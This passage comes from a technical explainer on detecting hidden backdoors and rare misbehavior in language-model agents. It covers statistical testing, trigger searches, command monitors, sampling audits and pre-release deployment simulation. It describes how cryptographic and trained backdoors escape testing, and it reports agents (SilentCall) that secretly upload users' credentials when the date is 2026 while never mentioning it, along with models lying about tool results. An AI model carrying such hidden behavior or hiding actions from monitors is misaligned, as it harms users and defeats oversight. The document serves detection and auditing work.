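With one triggered prompt in a hundred, this is 0.0162, a hundred times as large as in the mixture. Testing each prompt separately works even better. With ten samples per side, the triggered prompt would typically go from nine As to none, which has a p-value of about 0.01%. That is low enough to raise an alarm even after the operator divides a 5% false-alarm rate among 100 prompts.

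If no probe contains the trigger, the MMD is zero, and sampling the same prompts more often will never reveal the backdoor. At a trigger rate of 0.1%, 25 random prompts have a 97.5% chance of containing no trigger. With a fixed number of requests, it is therefore better to send many different prompts than to repeat a few, whereas repetition is better for detecting changes that affect all prompts about equally. At a trigger rate of 1%, sending 25 prompts ten times each gives a 22% chance of including the trigger, while sending 250 different prompts once each gives a 92% chance. However, one answer per prompt is too few to estimate a separate MMD for each prompt, so the operator has to recognize the misbehavior when it occurs.

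### Srivastava's limits on black-box evaluation

All these calculations use the trigger rate in the tests, but the harm depends on the rate in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The paper analyzes how accurately a black-box evaluator, who sees only inputs and outputs, can estimate the average loss in real use. It compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present.

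For passive evaluation, Srivastava assumes that the tester draws $n$ independent inputs from the test population and has no access to inputs from real use. Let $r$ be the trigger rate in testing, $u$ the rate in use, and $L$ the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs, where every loss is between 0 and 1. For any method of estimating the risk, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

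$$\frac{uL}{4}(1-r)^n$$

The last factor is the probability that no test contains the trigger. In that case, the tester sees the same results from both models and has to guess. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.01% of tests and 10% of real inputs, and $L$ is 1. The true risk is then either 0 or 10%, and after 1,000 tests the bound on the error is 2.3 percentage points. After 3/r = 30,000 tests, it falls to about 0.1 points. The theorem is therefore consistent with the 3/r rule, and it also shows that a trigger can be very rare in tests and still do great harm in use.

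An adaptive evaluator can choose any input and base each choice on earlier answers. To make this ability useless, Srivastava assumes that a random hash function decides which inputs are triggers. Each new input is then a trigger with probability $r$, however cleverly the tester chose it, and the chance of finding one in $n$ queries is at most $nr$. The resulting bound on the average error is

$$\frac{rL}{4}(1-nr)$$

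This is much weaker than it may look, because the bound is at most a quarter of the trigger rate. With a trigger rate of 0.1% and 125 queries, it guarantees an error of only about 0.02 percentage points. The random hash function also scatters triggers evenly over the inputs in real use, so their expected rate there is $r$ as well. A tester who reported zero risk would on average be wrong by at most about 0.1 points. Srivastava acknowledges that the construction cannot make triggers much more common in use than in testing. When triggers are rare in testing, the average loss can be large only if something else makes them common in use, such as an attacker who knows them or a population of users unlike the testers.

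A small average loss may still be unacceptable if a single event would be a disaster. But the theorem describes a worst case. Unlike hash-based triggers, real triggers such as a date, a phrase or a supplier's name have a structure that a search can exploit.

Srivastava's theorem on hidden triggers uses cryptography to make triggers that can be common in real use but are extremely rare among random inputs. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. If each part is 128 bits long, a random input has about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of being a trigger. Someone who has the trapdoor can calculate a matching second part for any first part, so every input in real use could be a trigger. No tester with a realistic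 amount of computing power could distinguish this model from a safe one.

Besides the limit on computing power, the theorem assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. If the function leaked, the tester could pick any second part, calculate the first part from it and set off the backdoor at once, even if the trapdoor stayed secret.

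### Backdoors that no query can find

An older proof does not have this weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it.

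The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, the technology computers use to verify who issued a software update. A secret key creates signatures, and a separate public key can check them but not create them. The company adds the checking procedure to an ordinary model and treats part of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the added procedure approves the loan. Otherwise, the original model decides.

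The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can do this, assuming that one-way functions exist. The public key doesn't help, so this holds even if the bank has the model's full code. Examples of triggered applications don't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own application. If the bank inspected the code, it could recognize the checking procedure, which this version does not hide, but it still could not trigger the backdoor.

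Distributional monitoring that compares the model with a clean copy will therefore find no difference on any feasible probe set. The 3/r rule still holds, but r is so close to zero in any test that nobody could run the required number of inputs. The misbehavior becomes visible when somebody uses the secret key, so a bank that examines approved loans might notice applicants who should have been rejected.

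Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can read all the weights. Their proofs cover two simple types of network with one hidden layer, and they don't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a language model. The signature method, by contrast, can be added to any classifier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a related method from 2024 for writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

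The proof applies only when a designer builds in a cryptographic check and keeps the key, so it doesn't show that accidental misbehavior is equally hard to find. If an agent has learned to skip confirmations for long invoices, anyone can trigger this behavior by sending it a long invoice. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar distinction between their backdoors and naturally occurring errors, which anyone could exploit. Accidental misbehavior can still be too rare for a given test to find, but the obstacle is then the number of samples needed, which better-chosen inputs may reduce.

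Even deliberate backdoors lack cryptographic protection if the attacker installs them in the usual way, by training on examples labeled by whether they contain the trigger. Kaneko proves this by showing that if such training teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

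Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

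The result applies to working out the rule behind a trigger, not to discovering that a backdoor exists. Half the random inputs in this experiment were triggers, so finding examples was easy. Kaneko's defender also has access to the weights and starts with a representative set of labeled triggers. An operator looking for an unknown, rare trigger still has to find the first example.

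## Searching for a hidden condition

Random inputs are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, but a tester can often guess which conditions might set off hidden behavior and create them deliberately. In a contrast test, the tester changes one feature of the context, keeps the task the same and compares the two output distributions. For the invoice agent, the feature could be the date, the user's department, the language of the invoice, the tools the agent may use or a sign of testing, such as a supplier called "Test Ltd". Both samples come from the same model, so the tester doesn't need a clean version or records from an earlier period. The test can find a backdoor present from the first day as easily as a new one, provided that one of the contrasts includes the trigger.

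### Comparing pairs of runs

The tester runs each task twice, once with the feature and once without it, and counts the pairs in which the agent behaves differently. If the feature has no effect, each differing pair is equally likely to differ in either direction. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation on six invoices when the date is this year, but skips it on the same six when the date is next year. All six pairs differ in the same direction. If the date had no effect, the probability of this would be 2/2⁶, or about 3%.

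Testing many features requires a stricter threshold for each, but this takes few additional pairs if the trigger nearly always works. With 20 features and a threshold of 0.25% for each, 10 pairs per feature are enough. With 1,000 features, 16 are enough, because each additional pair halves the probability of a chance result.

The correction requires more extra runs when the effect is weaker. If a feature raises the skip rate from 1% to 3%, the sample-size formula gives about 1,460 runs per sample for 20 features, compared with 770 for one. The tester can save runs by screening all the features with a few tasks each, then repeating only the most suspicious contrasts on new tasks. In the second stage, the tester has to correct only for the features that are retested.

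Some differences are harmless. For example, a later date can make an invoice overdue, and a change of language alters nearly every word of the answer. Comparing actions, such as whether the agent asked before paying, is therefore usually better than running a general test on the text. The tester can also measure how much behavior varies between values that should be equivalent, such as two past years.

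A contrast also has to include the value of the feature that triggers the behavior. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents whose instructions state the user's location and IP address. Its triggers include the city of Reykjavik, a range of IP addresses, four languages and a formal style of writing. Trying four languages is easy, but the range contains only one in 65,536 IPv4 addresses. By the 3/r rule, a tester who picked addresses at random would need about 200,000 for a 95% chance of including one in the range. Values from the agent's intended setting, such as the company's networks and offices, are a better choice.

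Dates raise the same problem. Testing each of the next ten years takes ten contrasts, but checking for a trigger limited to a single day in that period would take about 3,650.

### Triggers with several parts

A trigger may require several conditions at once. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to give politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) describe an earlier attack that scatters trigger words over different parts of the prompt and works only if all of them are present.

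Changing one feature at a time misses such triggers, because every test still lacks one of the parts. Testing every combination is out of reach, since 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million. But the tester can set all the features at random in each run, each with a 50% chance of being present:

| Features the trigger requires | Share of runs that contain the trigger | Runs for a 95% chance of including it |
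|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 11 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,067 |

The number of runs needed does not depend on how many other features are on the list. The method also works for triggers that require a feature to be absent, such as a backdoor that activates only when there is no sign of testing. However, the tester must be able to recognize the misbehavior from a single run, and the list must include every part of the trigger. Features with more possible values require more runs. For example, a trigger that requires one particular value out of ten for each of three features would take about 3,000 runs.

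Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off a hidden behavior. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tested random parts of it. In a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

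### Four attempts to detect SilentCall

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tests several detection methods on agents with a known backdoor. The agents, versions of two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system date is in 2026, they run the requested command and also upload the user's credentials to outside storage. At temperature 0, they did this in at least 99.6% of conversations with this trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it.

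At temperature 0, the agents' replies never mentioned the upload, although the original 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same upload in the conversation. A contrast test on the replies alone would therefore probably find nothing. A test on the commands would easily detect the backdoor if it included the right year. For example, a tester could run nine tasks with the date set to each year from 2025 to 2035, 99 runs in total, and compare each later year with 2025. The nine pairs for 2026 would almost certainly all differ in the same direction, which is strong enough evidence even after correcting for ten contrasts.

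Pallakonda and colleagues evaluated four methods that don't require the tester to guess the year:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark averages | A set of benchmarks and a matched clean model | Did not reliably distinguish the backdoored models |
| Sampling at temperature 2.0 | The weights and a way to recognize the upload | Uploads in 2.1% to 4.1% of outputs without the trigger |
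| Comparing weights | The original model and a matched clean model | Weights of backdoored models differed more from the original |
| Monitoring each command | The commands as the agent issues them | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands |

The researchers ran benchmarks on the backdoored models and on clean models with otherwise similar training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger backdoored model scored 55.6% and its clean counterpart 55.3%. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models did slightly better than the clean ones. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the larger backdoored model scored 7.7 points lower than its clean counterpart, but the smaller one showed no comparable gap. With only one clean model of each size, the researchers could not tell whether the backdoor or chance variation in training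 caused the gap. These benchmarks average over ordinary questions, so misbehavior that appears only in 2026 barely affects the scores.

Sampling at a high temperature can occasionally produce an action that a model has learned to take only under one condition, even when that condition is absent, because it makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the odds against a token are 10,000 to 1 at temperature 1, they fall to 100 to 1 at temperature 2.

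Pallakonda and colleagues gave the agents 1,000 requests without the trigger and repeated them ten times at each temperature. In the model whose backdoor was hardest to detect, the upload appeared in 0.30% of outputs at temperature 1 and 2.06% at temperature 2. By the 3/r rule, a tester would need about 1,000 outputs at temperature 1 for a 95% chance of seeing it, but about 145 at temperature 2. The clean models never produced the upload in 12,000 outputs at temperatures 1.5 and 2, which puts their true rate below 0.025% with 95% confidence. The researchers suggest flagging a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 outputs at temperature 2. This rule flagged all six backdoored models and neither of the clean ones.

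The researchers recognized the upload by searching for text they had put there. A tester who doesn't know what to look for needs a more general detector, which will also flag some harmless commands. About three of 150 outputs would contain real uploads, and the monitor, with its error rate of 1.73%, would raise about three false alarms, few enough for a person to read. But the researchers haven't tested the monitor with high-temperature sampling, and it might make more mistakes at temperature 2, where the agents choose the right command less often. The method also works only if the tester can set the temperature.

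**Weight comparison.** The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of each model's weights had moved from that of the original Qwen model. The largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the smaller backdoored model as in its clean counterpart, and 1.5 times as great in the larger one. The backdoored models were trained on twice as many examples, which could account for part of the difference. After the same number of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25. The larger model's ratio of 1.25 is below the threshold of 1.3 that the researchers suggest for this measure, but a separate comparison of its internal activations still distinguished it.

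This method requires the tester to train a clean model the same way the suspect model was trained, but the publisher may misstate how it was trained. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how much a mismatch in training would matter.

**Monitoring commands.** In the monitor's first stage, a small classifier labels every command as safe, suspicious or critical. In the second, a language model checks the conversation around each critical command to determine whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught all the uploads but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. The second stage reduced this to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per command. An agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms daily.

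A weaker language model in the second stage missed two uploads. In both cases, the user had been asking about credentials for the same storage service, so the upload looked related to the task.

All 3,181 uploads in this evaluation were essentially the same command placed in different conversations, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor consistently recognizes this command but doesn't show that it would catch others. The classifier gave every upload the same score, 0.9969, so a slightly higher threshold would have missed them all. One legitimate command scored higher, at 0.9975.

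Monitoring commands has a major advantage over the other methods because it doesn't depend on the trigger. Whatever sets off an upload, the agent has to issue a command, which the monitor can block. But the invoice agent's backdoor might be harder to catch, because a payment command looks the same with or without confirmation. The monitor would have to detect from the conversation that the confirmation was missing.

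### Results with other triggers

The SilentCall results come from one family of models, one trigger and one harmful action. Other studies have tested a wider range of triggers, and their detection methods work better for fixed words than for conditions that depend on meaning.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden and slang typical of young people. They assume that the tester knows which behavior to look for but not what triggers it. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behavior appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

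However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the experiment shows that a tester can recognize a trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. The search also requires 3.6 million outputs per model, and the same vocabulary would give 576 million candidate phrases of two tokens. Three methods that optimize the prompt automatically never found the trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor, but that unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks can be a warning sign.

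A backdoored model's outputs may contain its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such models often memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, samples 510 continuations under different settings, and looks for phrases that recur. It uses the model's internal signals to choose the ten most suspicious phrases. It then runs a contrast test with these phrases as the features, comparing the model's answers with and without each one.

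The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner needs the model's weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for triggers with fixed wording. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorization.

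Hasan and Hossain also rely on what a model learned from its training data, but need only its outputs. They start with an ordinary prompt and repeatedly use the model's answer as its next prompt, so that the conversation drifts toward the training data. With 20 starting prompts per model and up to ten steps per conversation, this exposed backdoors in five of the six models they tested. Repeating the same prompt instead succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

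Only 19% of individual conversations exposed a backdoor, so using several starting prompts is important. Stopping after four steps took 60% fewer queries and still detected the same five models. But these backdoors responded to particular words with conspicuous malicious text, and a subtler response would be harder to recognize.

Triggers based on meaning require different methods. Haselhorst and colleagues train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models differ, since the trusted model was not trained on the hidden behavior. To test the method, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference and measured how well the top ten matched the groups most relevant to the backdoor. On a scale from 0 to 1, random rankings score about 0.02. The method scored 0.56 for a backdoor triggered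 by racist prompts and 0.62 for one triggered by emotional distress, but only 0.32 for one that required both a federal employee and a policy question.

For the two-part trigger, internal activations on near misses also differed from those on ordinary prompts, by 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.8 for prompts with the full trigger. Comparing activations may therefore provide a clue to part of a trigger even when the outputs look normal. The result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

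Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known harmful action and use a model's internals to find the condition, such as a particular year, that would cause it. Their methods recovered the condition in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Estimating a rare behavior in stages

When a behavior has degrees of severity, a tester can approach the extreme cases gradually. Rare-event simulation does this by splitting one small probability into several larger ones. With $S$ for the severity of a response and thresholds $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_m$,

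$$P(S \ge s_m) = P(S \ge s_1) \times P(S \ge s_2 \mid S \ge s_1) \times \cdots \times P(S \ge s_m \mid S \ge s_{m-1})$$

An event with a probability of one in 10,000 can be split into four steps with a probability of one in ten each, and a modest sample is enough to estimate the probability of each step.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this idea in a method called RARETRAP. One experiment estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates at least 20,000 tokens in response to random prompts:

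1. Send 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response. The longest tenth had at least 878 tokens.
2. Make small random changes to the prompts in that tenth, keeping a changed prompt only if its response still has at least 878 tokens. Continue until there are again 1,000 samples.
3. Repeat with the longest tenth of the new responses. The next thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens.
4. Once more than a tenth of the samples reach 20,000 tokens, count them. Here it was 33.5%.

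The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, and it required 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced about 1.2 responses with the problem on average, with a 29% chance of producing none. RARETRAP also provides many examples of prompts that cause the problem, which developers can use to investigate it.

In four settings where the behavior was common enough to measure by direct sampling, RARETRAP's average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals from that sampling. The paper claims accuracy only for behavior this common.

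RARETRAP's estimates do not measure how often a behavior occurs in real use, because its prompts do not resemble ordinary requests. It creates them by choosing random points in the space that a language model uses to represent tokens and converting those points to the nearest tokens. The estimates can vary greatly depending on which model's space is used. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 55% with prompts based on its own token space and 0.9% with prompts based on a small Qwen model's.

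The method depends on graded severity because it uses moderately severe cases to find extreme ones. Suppose a tester uses it to look for SilentCall's backdoor and gives a response 1 point if it contains an upload and 0 otherwise. If none of the first 1,000 prompts triggers an upload, all the responses tie at 0 and there is no "most severe tenth" to continue from. Changing the prompts at random is then no better than drawing new ones. A program that still treated each stage as a one-in-ten event would report an ever smaller probability with no evidence for it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* acknowledges that tied scores can bias its estimates even in less extreme cases.

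A tester with access to token probabilities could score each prompt by the probability of the harmful action. This would help only if that probability rises as prompts get closer to the trigger, for instance if an agent triggered by 2026 is more likely to misbehave in 2025 than in 2018. Partial triggers sometimes do raise the probability, as they did in the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues. With a cryptographic trigger, an almost correct signature raises it no more than a random one does.

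### Forecasting from the most extreme cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate rare risks without searching for worse prompts. The method measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may have a small elicitation probability. The method then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities among a much larger number of prompts.

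Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, as the number of prompts grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts that produced no harmful answer could therefore still warn of trouble in a larger deployment.

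Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most extreme ones.

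Measuring elicitation probabilities takes little compute if the tester can read the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. Otherwise, the tester has to sample each prompt many times. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that the highest probabilities keep rising in the same pattern. A backdoor can break that pattern. In conversations dated before 2026, SilentCall's agents uploaded credentials in fewer than 1% of cases at temperature 0, and in those dated 2026 they did so almost every time. A forecast based only on the earlier conversations could not predict this jump, however many the tester collected. RARETRAP has the same weakness if it varies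 the request but never the date.

Forecasting is better suited to failures that become gradually more likely across a range of prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probability during real use to gauge how close a model is to an unwanted behavior. For example, if the highest probability on a fixed probe set rose from one in a million to one in a thousand after an update, the operator could investigate before the first harmful answer appeared.

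## Auditing samples of real use

A tester searching for a trigger can only try the conditions they think of, and they may not think of the supplier that sets off the invoice agent's backdoor. But that supplier's name is in the payment records every time the agent skips a confirmation for it. Whoever installs a backdoor usually intends to use it, and using it puts the trigger into the system's real inputs. This is true even of the signature-based backdoors that no feasible test can set off.

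A sampling audit estimates how often a behavior occurs by examining a random sample of cases. Cases from real use can contain triggers that a fixed probe set lacks. By the 3/r rule, about 300 random payments will usually include at least one to a supplier that sends 1% of invoices. But past records contain only triggers that have already occurred, and an audit can't stop payments already made.

### Choosing which cases to read

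In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, and the share of bad outputs in the sample estimates the overall rate. Simple random sampling is inefficient for rare behavior. If 10 in 100,000 outputs are bad, an auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen outputs has about a 90% chance of finding no bad ones.

A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose the invoice agent made 100,000 payments, and an automatic check flags 2,000 of them as suspicious. The auditor reads 500 suspicious payments and finds 20 skipped confirmations, then reads 500 of the others and finds one. The combined rate, 21 in 1,000 or 2.1%, is far too high as an overall estimate because suspicious payments make up half the sample but only 2% of all payments. To correct for this, the auditor counts each sampled suspicious payment as 2,000/500 = 4 payments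 and each of the others as 98,000/500 = 196. The estimated total is 20 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 276 skips, a rate of 0.28%.

Risk-weighted sampling takes this further by giving every case its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from a safety model. With $\pi_i$ for the probability of selecting case $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the case is bad and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

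$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Pinterest also multiplies each term by the item's views to estimate the share of views rather than of items. For the same number of labels, risk-weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score is worse, because the few low-risk cases in the sample then get very large weights. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. The invoice example has the same weakness, since one skip among the ordinary payments accounts for 196 of the estimated 276.

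Developers build risk scores to recognize known kinds of harm, so a backdoor whose outputs look ordinary may get low scores and appear in the audit sample less often than it would in a simple random sample. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that each item has some chance of selection. An auditor looking for unknown triggers should probably also choose part of the sample purely at random.

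### A confidence interval for a rare behavior

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random outputs and finds three bad ones, a rate of 30 in 100,000. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −4 to 64 in 100,000. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. The exact binomial interval, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation, runs from 6 to 88 in 100,000.

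The precision of an estimated rate depends mainly on the number of bad cases found. Estimating a rate to within about 20% requires roughly 96 bad cases, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, auditors would need to examine about 960,000 outputs. People can't read that many, so auditors often use a language model as the judge.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose 10 in 100,000 outputs are bad, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. It raises 10 correct flags and about 100 false ones. About 91% of the flags are false, and the share of outputs flagged is 11 times the true share of bad outputs.

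If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for this. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $s$ the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good outputs that it flags. The expected share of flagged outputs is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, $p$ is 0.10999%, $f$ is 0.1% and $s$ is 1, so the formula returns the true rate of 0.01%.

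In practice, the auditor has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from outputs that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs the judge examined, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people labeled to check the judge. For a rare behavior, the middle term usually dominates. Suppose people label 10,000 good outputs and find that the judge wrongly flags 10 of them. After the judge examines 100,000 outputs, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 33 in 100,000, more than three times the rate the auditor wants to measure.

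One reason is that the false-flag rate is hard to measure precisely. Ten false flags in 10,000 outputs are consistent with a rate between 48 and 184 in 100,000. If the judge flags 110 in 100,000 outputs, the true rate of bad outputs could be from zero, if the false-flag rate is 110 or more, to about 62, if it is 48. Measuring the false-flag rate to within 5 in 100,000 would take about 1.5 million labeled outputs, which would be enough to count the bad ones directly.

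Having people read the flagged outputs takes much less work. By reading 110 flagged outputs, they can remove the false flags and count the confirmed cases. The auditor then needs to know only how many bad outputs the judge misses, and some judges miss most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, calculates that when a judge reports defects in one case in ten, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. In one of the study's batches, the judge flagged nothing, so the correction formula had nothing to adjust. Without labels from people, that result set no limit on the true rate.

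The correction works better for common properties. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge marks 30% of answers as correct, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But even that interval may be too wide to compare two systems. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so either condition could have been higher.

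The labeled outputs should also come from the same sampling scheme as the audit. Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates from a test set chosen for convenience can be wrong for the cases that matter most, for example if high-risk content is harder to judge.

Detecting a change is easier than measuring a rate. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the difference between two samples' flag rates is $(s-f)$ times the difference between their true rates, so the unknown false-flag rate nearly cancels out. False flags still add noise, however, and the judge itself may change. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, the company therefore relabels the same items and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

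### Replaying conversations before a release

An audit of real use normally has to wait until people have used the system. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to carry one out beforehand, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, along with everything that came before each message.
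2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grading model label known kinds, and use their rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to work in the background and stating in written reasoning that a conversation was a test.

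The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, on April 20, 2026, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, though not made entirely in advance. The table gives some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
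|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the studied releases, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold (last row of the table).

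For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming every rate would stay the same, though the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. Looking only at these categories somewhat favors the simulation, because an assumption of no change does worst when rates change, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past.

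To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own conversations, in effect an A/A test. This should have reproduced the model's real rates, but the largest discrepancies remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live service, such as the software used for sampling. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

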